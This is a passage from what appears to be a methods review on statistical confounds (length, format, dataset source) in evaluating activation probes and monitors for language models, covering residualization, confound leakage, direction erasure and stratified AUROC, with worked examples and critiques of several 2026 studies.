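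Yang and colleagues therefore match each paraphrase to the edit under study by the share of tokens changed. They use a paired test to compare the effects of the two edits on the same prompt. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study this way, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The reanalysis used 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed small effects, but the method did detect a small gender bias in a larger dataset of professional biographies.

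The same paired test would work for activations. Distance measures how far an activation moved but not in which direction, so a researcher should also compare how much each edit changes the probe's score. Using several kinds of paraphrase also helps. *TokDrift* (2025) found that renaming variables and changing the spacing in code shifted activations in clearly distinguishable ways, although neither changed what the code did.

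### Harmful and safe statements in Polarity-Aware CCS

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) uses matched statements to study contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train a probe without labels. CCS adds "Yes" to one copy of a statement and "No" to another, and trains the probe to give the two copies scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, with one close to 0.

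The researchers built three datasets. The first had 622 pairs that differed by rewording or negation, such as the claims that women are effective leaders and that they are too emotional to lead. The second had 625 pairs that differed only by negation. "Not" appeared in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a classifier that used only its presence would have an AUROC of just 0.53. The third replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt".

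Polarity-Aware CCS then checks whether the probe treats the two statements in a pair as opposites. One of its measures is the contradiction index:

CI = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

Here p is the probe's score for a statement with that ending. If the probe gives 0.9 to the safe statement ending in "Yes" and the harmful one ending in "No", and 0.1 to the other two, CI is 0.18. If it gives 0.5 to all four, CI is 0.5. The other measure, polar consistency, reflects whether accepting the safe statement goes with rejecting the harmful one. It is close to zero both when the probe separates the statements clearly and when it scores all four 0.5, so it is hard to interpret alone.

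Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models. In those with at least 2 billion parameters, probes at 28% of layers separated harmful statements from safe ones with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% of layers in smaller models. In the larger models, replacing "not" with "ttt" changed polar consistency by an average of 0.274 and CI by 0.322, while the two meaningful datasets differed by only 0.030 and 0.073, respectively. The researchers conclude that the measures respond to meaning rather than surface patterns.

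The control is good evidence that the probes depended on "not", but a strange string could also disturb the activations by making the text unlikely. The separation was also often weak, since the median CI associated with 75% accuracy was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 of a probe with no preference. The safe statements are often more positive and more accurate than the harmful ones, so the probes may have detected sentiment or truth instead of harm.

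### How wording and pooling change the direction

Using one template for every pair controls for the template, but the resulting direction may work only for that template. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested this for evaluation awareness by placing identical tasks inside six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use, which gave 36 contrasts for each model.

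Two directions built from the same contrast but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. Directions from different contrasts averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the wording, so larger models could appear either less or more aware of being evaluated.

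Adding more tasks would not solve this. Noël estimated the reliability of comparisons between models, on a scale where 1 means that score differences reflect only the models. With one contrast, reliability could not exceed 0.021, however many tasks were added. With more contrasts, it could reach 0.541. These estimates come from only four models and varied in later tests on other model families, but in every family, adding wordings helped more than adding tasks.

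The direction also depends on how researchers extract the activations. Llorente-Saguer compared two harm directions at the same layer in four small chat models. One was computed from the largest value in each dimension across the prompt's tokens, and the other from the last token's activations. The directions were 73 degrees apart on average, but each separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.90 when applied to the other's activations. Erasing the last-token direction lowered AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40 for last-token activations, but changed it by at most 0.02 for the maximum-value activations.

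Two random directions in a space this large would almost always be within a few degrees of perpendicular, so the harm directions do overlap slightly. Some disagreement between the two methods is unsurprising, because the maximum can take each number from a different token, producing a vector the model never computed. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to its extraction method, not necessarily the feature the model uses. The prompts came from AdvBench and Alpaca and were not matched pairs, but matching them would not make the two methods equivalent.

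### Differences that matching leaves behind

When the prompts in a pair differ by one word, that word is a cue. If "hide" appears only in misleading prompts, a probe can succeed by detecting "hide". Using many verbs makes this harder, but the probe might still learn a list of suspicious words. A better control uses each word in both classes, for example by adding an honest request to hide a spare key from burglars. The meaning then depends on the combination of words, as in the follow-up questions that Hollinsworth and colleagues used.

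Rewriting prompts with a language model introduces other cues. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes included an answer when it turned a request into a benchmark question. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations before the answers were removed, and 94% to 95% afterwards, so the answers had hidden part of the format effect. The harmless rewrites in *False Sense of Security* may have had similar quirks. Having the same model rewrite both prompts in a pair helps, provided it changes both by about the same amount.

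Matched prompts can differ from the text a monitor will receive. Real harmful requests may be long, vague or spread over several messages, and few have a harmless counterpart that differs by one word. A probe that works on short, tidy pairs still needs testing on realistic text.

Some variables will always remain unmatched, either because nobody thought of them or because the intended change also alters them. Replacing "repair" with "hide", for example, changes the word's frequency and emotional tone along with the intention. Response length is also difficult to match because the model writes the response, not the researcher.

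## Residualization

When researchers can't match texts on a nuisance variable, they can try to subtract its effect from the activations. Residualization uses regression to predict each activation from the nuisance variables and keeps only the unexplained part, much as brain-imaging researchers regress out head motion. It works on existing data and can handle several variables at once. But it can remove the signal under study, push a probe's accuracy below chance, or add information about the label that the activations did not contain.

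### The algorithm

Let H be a table of activations with one row per example and one column per coordinate, meaning one of the numbers in the activation. Let C be a table of the nuisance variables for the same examples, with an extra column of ones. The researcher fits a linear regression for every coordinate at once, using only the training examples, and subtracts its predictions from both sets:

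B = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀH, calculated on the training set

R_train = H_train − C_train B

R_test = H_test − C_test B

The researcher then trains a new probe on R_train and tests it on R_test. In cross-validation, the researcher holds out each part of the data, or fold, in turn and repeats the regression each time. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, recommend this fold-wise version for brain scans.

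On the training set, the calculation is a projection:

R = (I − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ)H

where I is the identity matrix. It removes whatever a weighted sum of the nuisance variables can reproduce, so in the training set every residual has zero correlation with every nuisance variable.

In this invented example, one coordinate equals the answer's length in hundreds of tokens, plus 1 if the answer is harmful:

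| Training answer | Length | Activation | Predicted from length | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Harmful | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Harmless | 3 | 3 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| Harmful | 4 | 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

One harmful and one harmless answer have the same activation, 3, but the residuals are positive for both harmful answers and negative for both harmless ones. A harmless test answer of 500 tokens has an activation of 5, the same as that of the longer harmful answer. Its residual is 5 − 6 = −1, so the new probe classifies it correctly.

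Residualization also removes some of the effect of harm. Harm adds 1 to the activation, but the average residuals of harmful and harmless answers differ by only 0.8. The harmful answers are longer on average, so the regression attributes part of harm's effect to length. With one nuisance variable, residualization leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the average difference due to harm, where r is the correlation between the nuisance variable and the label. None of the difference remains if r is 1. If 80% of harmful answers and 20% of harmless ones are long, as in an earlier example, r is 0.6 and 64% of the difference remains.

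Adding length to the probe as an extra input does not have the same effect as residualization. In ordinary regression, this would adjust the other coefficients for length. But as Snoek and colleagues point out, it doesn't adjust the probe's accuracy, which will tend to rise because length is a useful predictor.

The researcher can also leave the activations unchanged and adjust the labels, by predicting each label from length and training the probe on the remainder. The probe then predicts how much more or less harmful an answer is than its length would suggest. This requires a regression instead of a classifier, because the remainders are numbers such as 0.2 and −0.8 rather than 0 and 1.

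### When source and label coincide

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used residualization to test whether a model represents different types of reasoning. They took 250 questions from each of three datasets: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (finding the best explanation for some observations). They trained logistic probes on Qwen3-14B's activations at the last token of the prompt. At layer 32 of 40, the probes identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy.

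Sahoo and colleagues then regressed the activations on the source dataset, the number of answer options and response length. Probes trained on the residuals were right about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The researchers concluded that format explained the entire separation.

However, the design guarantees a result near chance, whatever the model represents. The proof is short:

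1. A regression that includes source leaves residuals that average zero within each source, even with other variables in the regression.
2. Each source contains only one reasoning type, so the residuals also average zero within each type.
3. A linear probe's score for a type is w · r + b, where r is the residual. Its average is therefore b for all three types, whatever the weights w.
4. The cross-entropy penalty is convex, so spreading a group's scores around their average can only raise the average penalty or leave it unchanged. The best weights on the training data are therefore zero.
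5. With equal numbers of each type, a probe with zero weights is right one third of the time.

Even if the model added a distinct vector to its activations for each type of reasoning, the regression would remove all three. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients slightly, so a small part of the averages could remain.

The paper partly acknowledges this problem in its limitations, which say that including source could remove genuine signal along with format and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length. But including source is certain to remove any average difference between the types. The suggested alternative would not fully solve the problem either. Only the abduction questions have two options, so regressing out the number of options forces the average residual for abduction to equal the average for the other two types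 combined. Response length is also a doubtful control because the model writes the response after computing the activation, so regressing it out risks over-adjustment.

The paper also seems to misreport the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the number of options, which it gives as 33.3%. Two options always mean abduction, so the classifier can get those 250 questions right. Guessing either of the other types for every four-option question gets another 250 right. The accuracy should therefore be about 66.7%, so the paper understates how well the number of options predicts the type.

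Other evidence in the paper is weak. Sahoo and colleagues compared each written solution with descriptions of the three reasoning types, and the closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. They treat this as barely above chance, but with 750 questions it is about five standard errors above the chance rate of 33.3%. They also pushed the activations from one type towards another while the model answered questions it had previously got wrong. This corrected 40% of the answers, while pushing in random directions corrected 31.7% on average, but the test used at most 15 questions.

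A probe for the source dataset also reached 100% accuracy, so the original result is not evidence that the model represents reasoning types. The residualized result is not evidence against this either. To test it, researchers would need more than one reasoning type within each source. Sahoo and colleagues suggest comparing types of reasoning within LogiQA.

### Accuracy below chance

Researchers sometimes run the regression on the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. Snoek and colleagues show that this can push accuracy below chance. They predicted sex from brain scans of 217 people, with brain size as the nuisance variable, which had a correlation of about 0.6 with the label. After whole-dataset regression, the classifier did worse than chance in every analysis of white matter and some analyses of grey matter. With fold-wise regression, accuracy was lower than without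 any correction but above chance in every analysis.

The bias arises because the residuals have to balance across the whole dataset. Suppose a nuisance variable coincides with the label, and a dataset has four harmful and four harmless answers. The residuals then add up to zero within each group:

| | Three training answers | One test answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1, 1, 1 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1, −1, −1 | 3 |

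The probe learns to predict harm from high values, so it gets both test answers wrong. This can happen even if the coordinate is pure noise, because any chance pattern in the training answers forces the opposite pattern in the test answers. When the nuisance variable only partly predicts the label, the effect is weaker, but it builds up over many coordinates. In simulations with no real signal, Snoek and colleagues found that accuracy fell as far as 0% with 1,000 features and a nuisance variable that matched the label perfectly. Fold-wise regression kept accuracy at chance.

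This bias can hide a real effect. Snoek and colleagues describe a 2013 study that tried to decode from brain scans which of two rules a person was following. After the researchers regressed out reaction time across the whole dataset, much of the decoding disappeared. A later study that controlled for reaction time differently found widespread decoding, so the regression may have caused the earlier loss.

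Sahoo and colleagues do not state whether they fitted their regression within each fold. Each activation had 5,120 coordinates and source matched the label exactly, so fitting the regression to the whole dataset should have pushed accuracy far below a third. Accuracy was 33.5%, which suggests that they fitted it within each fold, but ridge regression subtracts incompletely, and this could also have offset the downward bias.

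### Confound leakage

Even with fold-wise regression, residualization can make the label easier to predict. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, show how this happens with nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 or 1 and has nothing to do with harm. By chance, its average is 0.50 for harmful training examples and 0.52 for harmless ones. If the nuisance variable coincides with the label, the regression subtracts these averages:

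| | Original values | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 or 1 | −0.50 or 0.50 |
| Harmless | 0 or 1 | −0.52 or 0.48 |

The residuals in both groups average zero, so a linear probe learns nothing. But a decision tree, which classifies examples through a series of threshold comparisons, can classify every example correctly from these small offsets. The tree also works on test examples, because the subtraction uses each example's nuisance value, which here reveals its label.

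To measure the largest possible leak, Hamdan and colleagues used the label itself as the nuisance variable. In one test, a small decision tree predicted whether bank customers would open a term deposit. Residualization raised its AUROC from 0.75 to 0.98, although the residuals were almost perfectly correlated with the original features.

A rise like this could be legitimate if the regression had removed noise that was hiding a real signal. Hamdan and colleagues therefore shuffled each feature among the customers before the regression, which destroyed any real connection with the label. The AUROC was 0.48 before residualization and 0.99 after, so the regression must have added the information.

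Residualizing on the label improved the results of decision trees on eight of ten standard datasets, and those of random forests (which combine many trees) and small neural networks on seven each. Linear models got worse, as expected. Hamdan and colleagues also simulated weaker nuisance variables, whose correlation with the label was between 0.2 and 0.8, and found signs of leakage in five of the ten datasets.

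Leakage can also occur when features take many possible values. Subtracting averages can move a narrow group of values into the gap between two peaks of another group, which makes the groups easier to tell apart. After residualization, a random forest reached an R² of 0.23 using 100 random features unrelated to the outcome when the features were skewed. R² stayed slightly below zero when they were normally distributed.

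Hamdan and colleagues found the same problem in a realistic medical application, a random forest that used 6,016 speech features to identify ADHD in 126 people. Its AUROC rose from 0.71 on the original features to 0.86 after they regressed out age, sex, education and depression score, and to 0.91 when they regressed out only the depression score. It was still 0.84 with shuffled features, which means that much of the apparent success came from depression, which they had tried to remove.

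Leakage is easy to miss when the result looks plausible. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) used speech features to predict the scores of 231 healthy people on 66 measures of mental performance. They got the best results for two parts of a timed test of attention and mental flexibility, with R² values of 0.26 for the first and 0.21 for the second. These results agreed with earlier research, but both predictions were worse when the researchers did not regress out age, sex and education. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with shuffled features. For the first part, 20% of the shuffled versions did at least as well as the original. For the second, only 1.7% did, so that prediction probably contained some real signal.

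The shuffling test can miss leakage. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, the leak depended on differences in the feature's distribution between nuisance groups. Ordinary shuffling removed those differences and therefore the leak, while shuffling within each group revealed it. The researchers know of no test that can rule out leakage.

Linear probes avoid the leaks in these experiments, but many recent probes are neural networks. Activations have thousands of coordinates, and software often stores them with only two or three significant digits. When Hamdan and colleagues rounded a random feature to one digit, residualization raised R² from −0.08 to 0.70. A nonlinear probe in the reasoning study might therefore have scored far above chance on the same residuals, but its score would have been no better evidence about reasoning.

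### How the length correction changes the result

A regression removes only the relationship it can fit, and the effect of length is often curved. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, encountered this when they studied how activations change as a model writes out its reasoning. They treated the successive activations at one layer as a path and measured its directness:

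D = distance from the first activation to the last / total distance travelled

A random path of N equal steps ends about √N steps from its start on average, so its directness is about 1/√N. Longer paths therefore look less direct even if nothing else about them differs. Since models write more when a problem is hard, difficulty will appear to make their paths less direct.

To correct for length, Gjølbye and colleagues predicted directness from log length and correlated the residual with difficulty. On 500 programming problems, the median correlation for six reasoning models changed from −0.73 to +0.41. For comparable models without reasoning training, the corrected median was −0.04.

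The last two columns of the table give the rank correlation between the results of the logarithmic correction and those of each of three other corrections. Curvature variability measures how unevenly the path bends.

| Correction | Formula | Directness | Curvature variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | D = β₀ + β₁ log N + ε | – | – |
| Inverse square root | D = β₀ + β₁ N^(−1/2) + ε | 0.96 | 0.96 |
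| Log-log | log D = β₀ + β₁ log N + ε | −0.003 | 0.95 |
| Length bins | Compare solutions of similar length | −0.62 | 0.50 |

For directness, a correlation of −0.62 means that models with high values under one correction tended to have low values under the other. Gjølbye and colleagues report that the gap between reasoning models and the others on programming problems remained under all four corrections, though its size varied. The gap itself is therefore better supported than its size or the order of the models. For reasoning models, the median correlation between curvature variability and difficulty ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 depending on the correction, although Gjølbye and colleagues call this measure more stable.

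A simple case shows what the wrong formula leaves behind. Suppose directness is exactly 1/√N, with no effect of difficulty at all:

| Tokens | Directness | Residual, straight line in N | Residual, log N | Residual, N^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.050 | −0.021 | −0.008 | 0 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 |

The straight line leaves residuals that have no linear correlation with length but still dip at 400 tokens. If harmful answers tend to have about 400 tokens, a probe could use that dip. Gjølbye and colleagues corrected one number per solution, but a straight line can leave a similar pattern in every coordinate of an activation, and the right curve may differ between coordinates. Plotting the residuals against length can reveal any remaining dependence. In their check, directness kept little association with length, but curvature variability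 kept a moderate one.

### Erasing a direction

Residualization subtracts an amount that depends on each example's nuisance value. Direction erasure instead removes everything along a chosen direction, so once researchers have found the direction they no longer need the nuisance values. For a direction u of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the nuisance variable, removes the direction it uses from the activations, and repeats this until new classifiers do no better than chance. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) makes the smallest change to the activations that prevents linear classifiers from predicting the nuisance variable, and does so in one step. If the variable is dataset source, this gives every source the same average activation. LEACE would therefore have removed any average difference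 between reasoning types in Sahoo and colleagues' data, just as residualization did.

Erasure can remove part of a label's signal even if the nuisance variable and the label are uncorrelated. Suppose length moves activations along (1, 0) and harm moves them by (0.6, 0.8). Erasing the length direction reduces the harm vector to (0, 0.8). Residualization keeps the whole vector, because length does not predict harm.

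When Li and Kim subtracted directions for truth and plausibility from their grammar direction, with little effect on accuracy, they were using a form of erasure. They wanted to know whether the probes detected how acceptable a sentence sounds rather than whether it is grammatical. There was some overlap to remove. Grammar probes succeeded on 11.2% of tests involving plausibility, truth and other non-grammatical properties, compared with 55.9% of tests involving grammar. If φ is the direction for such a property and θ is the grammar direction, the subtraction gives

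θ_φ = θ − (θ · φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

Scoring activations with θ_φ gives the same result as erasing φ from the activations and scoring them with θ. In one version, φ was the average of the directions from 26 non-grammatical datasets, and in another it was the one direction most similar to θ, in case averaging had diluted the signal. The result held in both, except in some of the smallest models. This is good evidence that the probes did not mainly detect acceptability, but each version removed only one direction, and erasing all 26 together would be a stricter test.

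Li and Kim also ran a control in which φ was the average of 26 directions from other grammar probes. After this subtraction, their probes could no longer distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The method can therefore remove a signal, which makes the small effect of the other subtractions more convincing. But a drop to chance is hard to interpret, because if Li and Kim had mistaken that average for a nuisance variable, they would have concluded that their probes did not detect grammar.

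## Stratified evaluation

Stratified evaluation compares harmful and harmless texts only when they have similar values of a nuisance variable, such as length. It leaves the activations and the probe unchanged, so it avoids the errors that residualization can introduce. However, it uses less of the data, because it excludes every comparison between a long text and a short one.

### The procedure

A researcher divides the test set into strata, for example five groups of equal size by token count, and computes the probe's AUROC separately in each. They also compute the AUROC of token count itself in each stratum, to see how much it still predicts there. They should fix the boundaries before looking at the results, because trying several divisions and reporting the most favorable one would bias the evaluation. Stratifying by a mediator hides part of a real signal, just as adjusting for it does.

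To get a single number, the researcher averages the AUROCs, and the weights can matter a lot. Here is an invented example:

| Stratum | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Long | 50 | 50 | 0.60 |

Weighting by the number of texts gives 0.75. Weighting by the number of harmful texts gives 0.65, the chance that a random harmful text outranks a random harmless one from its own stratum. Weighting by the number of harmful–harmless pairs (900 and 2,500) gives 0.68, the share of all same-stratum pairs that the probe ranks correctly. Any of these weightings is acceptable if the researcher states the weights and reports the AUROC of each stratum.

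Each AUROC also needs a confidence interval, usually from a bootstrap, which repeatedly samples the test set with replacement and recomputes the AUROC each time. In *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009) describe software for medical tests that draws these samples within each stratum by default. They also advise resampling related observations together, such as both ears of one newborn in a hearing test. For a language model, these might be several answers to one question. Agnimo and colleagues used the same 1,000 resamples for token count and for each uncertainty score, which gives an interval for the difference between their AUROCs.

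### Same-stratum and cross-stratum pairs

The ordinary AUROC, computed on the whole test set at once, is called the pooled AUROC. Suppose we draw one harmful and one harmless text at random. The harmful text comes from stratum g with probability a_g, the share of harmful texts in that stratum. The harmless text comes from stratum h with probability b_h. If A_gh is the chance that a harmful text from g outranks a harmless text from h, adding up all the combinations gives

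pooled AUROC = Σ_g Σ_h a_g b_h A_gh

The terms with g = h are same-stratum pairs, and the rest are cross-stratum pairs. In the earlier example, where 80% of harmful answers and 20% of harmless ones were long, length alone had an AUROC of 0.80. Now suppose a probe ranks 65% of same-length pairs correctly but always scores long answers above short ones:

| Pair | Share of pairs | Length alone | Probe |
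|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 32% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Long harmful, short harmless | 64% | 1 | 1 |
| Short harmful, long harmless | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The pooled AUROCs of the probe and length differ by only 0.05, because the probe improves on length in just 32% of the pairs. The gap that matters is between the probe's 0.65 and length's 0.50, because it measures what the probe adds when length can't help.

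A pooled AUROC can also make a probe look worse than it is. A probe that ignored length and ranked 65% of all pairs correctly would have a pooled AUROC of 0.65, far below the 0.80 for length. But it would rank answers of equal length just as well as the first probe.

Janes and colleagues simulate a medical test that is equally accurate at two study centres but gives higher readings at one of them, and show that pooling the data can distort its apparent accuracy in either direction. When 36% of people at one centre and 83% at the other had the disease, pooling made the test look better than it was at either centre. When 50% of people at both centres had the disease, pooling made it look worse.

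As with within-pair ranking, a high within-stratum AUROC doesn't guarantee a good monitor. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that ranks perfectly inside every group but ranks texts from different groups almost entirely by group membership. With ten equally common groups, only 10% of pairs come from the same group. The score ranks all of those pairs correctly but only half of the others, so its pooled AUROC is 0.55.

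Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for milder versions of this problem in 35 uncertainty scores for 11,019 answers by Stable LM 2 12B to four sets of questions. In half of the data, they found 239 pairs in which one score beat the other on all four sets. In 66 of these pairs, combining the sets in certain proportions reversed the result. Replacing each score with its rank within its question set removed all 66 reversals. Many such reversals also depended on how the researchers graded the answers. Of 62 reversals found in the other half of the data, only 13 recurred in this half under all three grading methods.

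### Three studies that controlled for length

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested how well uncertainty scores predict wrong answers from three open reasoning models. Its own score, U-Lens, is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities multiplied by a measure of how closely the activation at the end of the reasoning aligns with directions for uncertainty. The entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. The directions come from contrasting words such as "ambiguous" with words such as "doubtless".

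For each model and question set, they divided the answers into ten groups by token count and averaged the AUROCs, weighted by group size. These are some of the results, averaged over the models and question sets:

| Score | Pooled AUROC | Change within length groups |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | −0.162 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | −0.094 |
| Average entropy | 0.673 | −0.015 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | −0.018 |

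Within the length groups, the score for length fell to 0.524, close to guessing. U-Lens beat length by 0.025 on the pooled data and by about 0.17 within the groups. TokUR, which reruns the model with small random changes to its weights, lost nearly half of its margin over guessing. Average entropy did worse than length on the pooled data but much better within the groups.

The average loss for U-Lens is small, but the models differ. Its AUROC fell from 0.732 to 0.684 on Gemma 4 and from 0.743 to 0.710 on Qwen3.5, but rose from 0.657 to 0.683 on Magistral. Controlling for length can raise an AUROC if a score varies with length in a way that doesn't match the errors.

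Comparing answers of similar length doesn't show how a score would respond if only the length changed. To test this, Braun and colleagues inserted counting sequences of up to 20,000 tokens into Gemma's reasoning on 24 easy questions and kept the answers the same. The alignment measure changed modestly and then levelled off. Average entropy fell towards the low entropy of the predictable filler, so the full U-Lens score would probably fall too, but they did not test the full score this way.

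A detector of invented details in tool calls, such as a travel date the user never gave, also performed well across call lengths. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) trained a small set of extra weights that runs alongside Qwen3-4B, modifies its activations and then generates a verdict. Its AUROC was 0.966, 0.965, 0.980 and 0.955 from the shortest quarter of the calls to the longest.

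Length could explain little of this detector's success. The share of faulty calls rose from 45% in the shortest quarter to 70% in the longest, so a score based only on the quarter would have an AUROC of about 0.59. In the longest tenth, the detector's AUROC dropped to 0.865 (standard error 0.080), but that group had only 31 calls, about 11 of them correct, so the drop could easily be chance.

Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, compared sentences of exactly the same length. They trained probes on sentence embeddings (vectors that each summarise a sentence) to predict how many separate statements human annotators would find in each sentence. For example, "Ann met Bob, who lives in Rome" contains two.

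Token count had a rank correlation of 0.810 with the annotators' counts, higher than those of two of the three probes. After Li and colleagues adjusted for token count, the probes still had correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. Token count's own correlation was then −0.042, indistinguishable from zero, but this is less informative because adjusting a variable for itself necessarily leaves almost nothing of it.

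Li and colleagues then formed 2,341 pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens but different numbers of statements. Unlike matched prompts, the sentences in a pair could differ in everything except length. Token count therefore couldn't rank the sentences in a pair, but the probes ranked 67% to 71% of the pairs correctly. CPIDR, a method that estimates the number of statements from parts of speech, had a raw correlation of 0.659 but ranked only 42% of the pairs correctly, so its correlation had depended on length. The published intervals for these percentages are probably too narrow, because the researchers resampled the pairs as if they were independent, although they come from only 539 sentences.

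### Wide strata and empty strata

Texts in the same stratum can still differ in length. Suppose the chance of harm rises steadily from 20% for the shortest texts to 80% for the longest. Length alone then has these AUROCs:

| Number of equal-sized strata | Average AUROC of length within them |
|---|---|
| 1 (no stratification) | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.52 |

Real data show a similar pattern. In *UMAS* (2026), which measures uncertainty in systems of several language models, length had a pooled AUROC of 0.663 and still reached 0.560 within length quartiles. Braun and colleagues used ten groups and got 0.524. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's AUROC with that of length in the same strata, not with 0.5. The stratum with the longest texts needs particular care because it often covers a wide range of lengths. In Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's study, the longest quartile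 ran from 174 to 853 characters.

Narrower strata contain fewer texts, and stratifying by several variables at once reduces the number in each stratum much further. For example, five length groups, four formats, ten languages and five likelihood groups produce 1,000 combinations. A test set of 2,000 texts would average two texts per combination, and many combinations would be empty.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also stratified by the number of required parameters and the number of conversational turns, but only one variable at a time. Combining their four length groups with the three groups for each of the other variables would have left about eight calls per combination. Stratifying by one variable at a time keeps the strata larger, but the other variables can still differ within them.

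A stratum with only harmful or only harmless texts has no AUROC, because it contains no harmful-harmless pairs to rank. The researcher has to exclude it, so the result doesn't apply to those texts. If dataset source coincides perfectly with the label, stratifying by source leaves no usable strata. In Sahoo and colleagues' reasoning study, stratifying by source would have shown that the question couldn't be answered with the data, whereas residualization produced a chance result that looked like a finding.

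### Matching, reweighting and adjusted ROC curves

Nearest-neighbour matching avoids fixed boundaries between strata. The researcher pairs each harmful text with the harmless text closest to it in length, discards pairs whose lengths differ by more than a set limit, and counts how many of the remaining pairs have the harmful text scored higher by the probe. With several nuisance variables, the researcher can match on a combined distance or on the probability that a text is harmful, as predicted by a model from those variables alone. Texts with similar predicted probabilities may still differ in length or language, so the researcher should check that the matched groups are balanced on each variable.

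Another method balances the two classes without pairing individual texts. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested detectors that use a model's activations to flag unusual inputs. Saghir sampled equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each length group, then computed a single AUROC over all the sampled texts. On spam messages, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530, while another's rose from 0.528 to 0.805. For Saghir's own detector, this matching kept only 30% of the spam dataset, so the result describes only lengths found in both classes.

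Balancing length across the classes still leaves comparisons between long and short texts. Suppose half of each class in the earlier example is long. Half of the pairs then have the same length, and the probe ranks 65% of them correctly. It always scores the long text higher in the other pairs, so it ranks half of them correctly. Its AUROC is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.575, lower than the within-stratum value of 0.65. This AUROC measures how well the probe would rank texts in a population where length and harm are unrelated.

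Reweighting achieves the same balance without discarding any answers. Each long harmful answer counts as 0.625 answers and each short one as 2.5, with the weights reversed for harmless answers. The AUROC is again 0.575, but it is less precise because 20 short answers carry half the weight in the harmful class. A standard formula shows that the 100 harmful answers provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

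Weights can also replace strata. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) defines an AUROC around a chosen patient by weighting the pairs of people it compares. If all the weights are equal, it becomes the ordinary AUROC. A researcher could do the same for text length by giving more weight to texts close to a chosen length, then gradually increasing that length.

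Medical researchers often use a covariate-adjusted ROC curve. An ordinary ROC curve plots the share of positives caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The adjusted version that Janes and colleagues describe replaces each positive's score with its percentile among negatives that have the same value of the nuisance variable. For example, a harmful 400-token answer that outscores 90% of harmless 400-token answers has a percentile of 0.9. The adjusted AUROC is the average of these percentiles over all positives.

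With strata, this gives the same result as averaging the strata's AUROCs, weighted by their numbers of positives. For a continuous variable such as length, researchers can instead estimate the percentiles with a regression fitted to the negatives, but the result then depends on how well the regression fits. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) recommends the adjusted curve when a test is equally accurate at every value of the nuisance variable, and separate curves when its accuracy varies.

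### Thresholds and false alarms

A probe can have the same AUROC in every stratum and still cause far more false alarms in some than in others. Suppose the scores of short harmless answers are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harm adds 1.5 to a score, and a long answer adds 1. If 80% of harmless answers are short, a threshold of 2 gives an overall false-alarm rate of 5%:

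| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Harmful answers caught | 31% | 69% |

Long harmless answers are seven times as likely as short ones to cause a false alarm. If half of the harmless answers in deployment were long, the same probe's overall false-alarm rate would rise to 9%.

Li and colleagues found a gap like this in a model that judges whether a statement belongs to a given sentence. The model had an AUROC of 0.977, but at a threshold of 0.5 it wrongly accepted 43% of the unrelated statements that were definitions, such as "X is an actor", and only 11.7% of the others. Definitions made up just 5% of the unrelated statements, so the problem barely showed in the overall error rate of 13%. Many of these definitions were true in the context of the full document, so part of the gap comes from how the researchers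 defined an error.

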